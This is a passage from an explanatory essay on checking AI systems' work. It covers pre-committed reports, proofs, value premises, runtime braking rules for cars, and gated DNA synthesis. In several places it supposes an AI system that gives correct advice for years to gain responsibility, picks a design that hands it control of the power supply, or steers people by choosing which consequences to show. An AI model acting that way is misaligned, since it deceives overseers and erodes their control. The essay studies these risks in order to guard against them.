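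The best defence is to decide in advance what the system must report. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, had to describe each method before they saw its score and couldn't change the description afterwards. People could set a list of tests in advance and reject any report that leaves one out. They could also reward a second system for pointing out relevant facts that the first omitted. But a list covers only what people thought to include, and the second system may fail to detect what is missing. It's also risky to let an AI system pick a few key studies for people to read. Bowkis and colleagues observe that this makes the evidence easier to combine, but people then have to trust the system's choice.

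### Good advice from a system with bad motives

Checking a claim doesn't show why the system made it. Karnofsky compares the problem to that of Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean for years because he hid his drug use so well. He also mentions King Lear, who had to predict how his daughters would treat him once they had power from how they behaved while he still had it. A system that wanted power might give correct, checkable advice for years because this was the best way to gain more responsibility.

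Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people who check every proof don't need to know the system's motives. This is right as long as the people checking don't stop because the system has a good record. They also need to limit the system's choices. In the earlier example, 1,000 accelerator designs met the specification, and the system picked one that gave it control of the power supply. Choosing one of 1,000 options gives a system about as much influence as making ten yes-or-no decisions.

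People could reduce this influence by asking for all 1,000 designs and picking one at random, or by asking for the cheapest. If a question has only one correct answer, the system has no such influence, although it could still refuse to answer. The system has much more freedom when people ask for a research plan or an essay, so its motives matter more.

### Premises that no one can prove

Some premises can't be proved because they are about what people value. Biologists might be able to estimate how likely a virus fragment is to cause an outbreak and how many lives a vaccine would save. But whether the benefit justifies the risk also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, which can't be proved from the facts alone.

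People can state their values as premises and use rules to check what follows. Regulators already do something like this when they limit the yearly risk of death from an industrial plant and require its owners to show that they meet the limit, though nobody has proved that the limit is morally right. Dalrymple and colleagues think such limits should ideally come from public deliberation. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep the specification in human hands, and suggest secure hardware that changes a machine's rules only after a vote under an agreed procedure.

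This arrangement makes disagreements about values easier to see, but it doesn't settle them. People may also accept a principle that sounds sensible without realising what it implies. For example, a rule to minimise the expected number of deaths might require forcing people to take part in dangerous medical trials. An AI system could look for such consequences before anyone adopted the rule. People would then have to decide whether to accept the consequence or reject the principle, and the system could steer them towards a particular answer by choosing which consequences to show.

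### Decisions that are too fast to check

A self-driving car can't wait for someone to read an argument before it brakes. Engineers can instead check a simple safety rule in advance and let a small program enforce it.

Suppose a car has a top speed of 20 metres per second and can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. It needs at most 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the program measures the distance to a stationary obstacle ten times a second, the car can travel at most 2 metres between measurements. The program therefore only has to take over and brake when the obstacle is within 27 metres. A neural network can do all the other driving, and nobody has to understand its decisions.

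The guarantee depends on a dry road, working sensors and obstacles that stay still. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend programs that monitor for signs that such assumptions have failed, and a backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state. Switching off a car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous, but the car can usually brake or pull over instead. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an AI system running a company or defending a computer network during an attack.

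### Giving advice and acting alone

Checking is therefore much more useful when an AI system only gives advice. People can take as long as they need to examine a proof, and if they reject it, they lose only the benefit of using it. They can rely on a checked mathematical result even if the system that found it is hostile. Advice about actions in the world is riskier, because a plan can have effects that its specification doesn't mention. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore stronger for such plans than for theorems.

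If a system acts on its own, people need a guarantee that covers every situation it may meet, not only its latest conclusion. Chen and colleagues' agents developed training methods and also acted on their own. People could judge the methods by measuring the results, but they couldn't have learned from a perfect score what else an agent did while searching the internet or running code. The researchers had to control those actions separately, by isolating the hidden test data and having a monitor read the agents' code before it ran.

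People could give a system some freedom and put checks on particular actions. For example, an AI system might design any DNA, while the synthesiser made only the orders that came with a valid proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. These measures would cover only protected machines, so Tegmark and Omohundro want similar checks on computer chips, data centres, drones and other equipment, under worldwide standards. Without them, a system whose order one synthesiser rejected could look for a laboratory with an older machine.
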